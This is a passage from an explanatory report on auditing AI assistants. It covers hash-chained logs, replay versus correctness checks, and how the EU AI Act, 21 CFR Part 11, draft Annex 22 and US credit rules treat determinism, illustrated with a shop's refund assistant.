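One such check uses a chain of hashes, as Suzuki's pipeline does. In a simple version, if r_i is the i-th record and H is the hash function, the software computes

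h_i = H(r_i, h_(i−1))

Each record's hash depends on that record and the previous hash. If someone alters the fifth record, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person who controls the whole log could hide the change by recomputing the hashes from that record onward, so someone outside the company should keep a copy of the latest hash.

A valid hash shows only that the record has not changed since the software wrote it. Khatchadourian's software, for example, logged a temperature of zero that it had never sent to the provider, and that false entry would still have had a valid hash. Ozturk and Aydiner also distinguish the integrity of a record from the truth of the answer in it.

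Because of a fault, their own software dropped the text containing the correct answer while preparing the prompt in 118 of 221 selected test cases. A log of the search results alone would have been accurate but misleading, because it would have listed text that the model never received. After a repair, the text reached the model in all 221 cases. An audit log should therefore include the final prompt as well as the documents found.

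The evidence for Ozturk and Aydiner's own record format is still limited. Two verification programs agreed on all six checks for each of two artificial examples, but the organization that develops the product wrote both.

A company can use both methods, and the combination gives more information than either one alone.

| Hash check on the record | Regenerated output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
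| Passes | Matches the record | The record is intact and the stated configuration still produces it |
| Passes | Differs | The configuration has changed, or the record of it is incomplete |
| Fails | Matches the record | Something other than the output has changed, such as a date |
| Fails | Differs | Someone may have altered the output after the event |

For an agent, the company also has to store what each tool returned. The refund assistant looked up the kettle order on the day of the request, and the order database may have changed since. If the shop has now paid the customer, a new lookup would give the model a different input, so a different answer would not show that the original record was wrong.

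### What laws and standards require

The rules in this area mostly require properties other than deterministic output, though buyers often cite regulation to justify demanding it. Several of the rules do not yet apply.

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and certain products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A shop's refund assistant would probably fall outside both. *Article 12*, the act's logging rule as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The rule does not require the system to produce the same output twice.

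*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for a task or whether anyone exercised oversight. Replaying the model would not settle either question, because both concern what the people did.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires systems to perform "consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", as Suzuki quotes it. A consistently wrong system would not satisfy this. The wording also does not require identical text, since two differently worded answers can be equally accurate.

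The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July 2026. The logging rule now starts to apply on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and on August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Article 15 is in the same section and follows the same timetable.

The act also gives people a right to an explanation. This right, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, applies when a company relies on the output of most types of Annex III system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organization, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*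 (2026) that such explanations must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A replay that returns the same refusal doesn't give customers the reasons they would need to challenge it.

Before the July amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* listed August 2, 2026 as the start date for this right. The amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so companies should check how that affects the date before relying on it.

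In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. Suzuki quotes its requirement that companies validate their record systems for "accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance" and the ability to detect altered records. The regulation also requires audit trails. When a model prepares an assessment and an expert makes the final judgment, Part 11 covers the expert's recorded judgment. The FDA has used discretion in enforcing Part 11 since 2003. In 2026, the FDA and its Japanese counterpart published papers that list reproducibility across repeated runs among the properties to evaluate in medical devices that use generative AI.

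PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a European draft on drug manufacturing, comes closest to what many buyers ask for. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, consulted on the draft with the European Commission. The draft covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs, and it excludes large language models by name.

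However, determinism is required but not sufficient. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, on independent test data that includes rare cases. During testing, the system must record which features of the data contributed to each decision, so experts can check that those features are relevant. The company must also evaluate any change to the model or the process and decide whether to retest. The inspectors evidently drafted these further requirements without expecting identical outputs to satisfy them.

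The draft excludes language models because their output is probabilistic. That reason is weaker for a model that uses greedy decoding on a batch-invariant server, since it can return the same output each time for the same input, but the draft would still exclude it by name. Even without the exclusion, recording the features behind each decision would be difficult because a model's written reasoning may omit what influenced the decision.

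According to Pharmaceutical Online, the draft drew about 1,300 comments and was still a draft on November 4, 2026. The final version may be more permissive. The European Medicines Agency's *Good manufacturing practice* announced a workshop for June and July 2026 to ask experts how the annex could accommodate probabilistic models. An agency official told Cell & Gene (2026) that the comments favored rules based on risk and use over rules based purely on the technology.

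In 2025, Khatchadourian and Franco cited two sets of US banking guidance, the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 and guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Both required banks to validate their models independently, monitor them and document their behavior. The researchers also cited a call for "consistent and traceable decision-making" from the Financial Stability Board, an international body, and treated identical output as the way to meet it. But consistency can also mean treating similar customers alike. A bank's model could return the same text every time an application is replayed and still treat two similar applicants differently because they worded their applications differently.

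The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles rejected applicants to a statement of the specific reasons for the refusal. If a model rejects an application because of one factor but cites another, reproducing its output will give the same wrong reason.

| Rule | Main requirement | Property it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs of events | Auditable |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy and robustness throughout the system's lifetime | Correct and robust |
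| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for the affected person | Explainable |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Validated record systems and audit trails | Reliable and auditable |
| Draft Annex 22 | Identical outputs, accuracy tests and a record of contributing features | Deterministic, correct and explainable |
| US bank guidance cited in 2025 | Independent validation, monitoring and documentation | Correct and auditable |
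| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for refusing credit | Explainable |

Only the draft annex mentions identical outputs. Suzuki, who sells a deterministic product, also acknowledges that current regulations do not require byte-for-byte reproducibility and presents it as an engineering standard that makes other checks easier.

### Auditing the refund assistant

The auditor of the refund assistant can start by comparing its log with the shop's payment system and the email the customer received. These records are independent of the log, so they can reveal actions missing from it. The auditor can then replay a few cases and compare the full text to see whether the assistant still runs under the recorded configuration.

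To check whether the decisions were right, someone who knows the returns policy has to decide a sample of cases without seeing the assistant's answers. If 59 randomly chosen decisions are all correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below about 5%. Replaying one decision 59 times would not support that conclusion, because it tests only one case.

A random sample can still miss an error that affects only one kind of request. If 2% of requests concern faulty goods bought more than 30 days ago, a random sample of 59 decisions would include only about one. The auditor should therefore sample that group separately. The shop could also group several months of decisions by product and by how customers described the defect, as the drug company did with its sites. A low refund rate for messages containing "has stopped working" would lead the auditor to the kettle problem.

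Repeatability is especially useful after the shop corrects the assistant. The shop can run the past year's stored requests through the new version and list every decision that changes. A person can first review the refusals that became refunds, since those customers may be owed money. The list would also show any refunds that the new version wrongly refuses. It would not include requests that both versions get wrong, so the shop would still need the separate check against its policy.

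| Audit question | Property | Test | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the assistant produce and do? | Auditable | Compare the log with the payment system and the customer's email | The message, final prompt, tool calls with arguments and results, and reply |
| Under which configuration? | Deterministic | Replay a random sample and compare the full text | Model and code versions, prompt template, settings actually sent, seeds, serving software and GPU type |
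| Was the decision right? | Correct | Have a person apply the returns policy without seeing the assistant's answer | The policy in force that day, and the person's decision and reasons |
| Would a similar case get the same treatment? | Robust | Reword messages, change facts that should reverse the answer, and compare past decisions by group | Test messages, expected answers, results for each version, and past decisions |
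| Why did the assistant refuse? | Explainable | Change one part of the message or order record at a time and rerun | Every altered input and its result, and the reasoning text, marked as model output |
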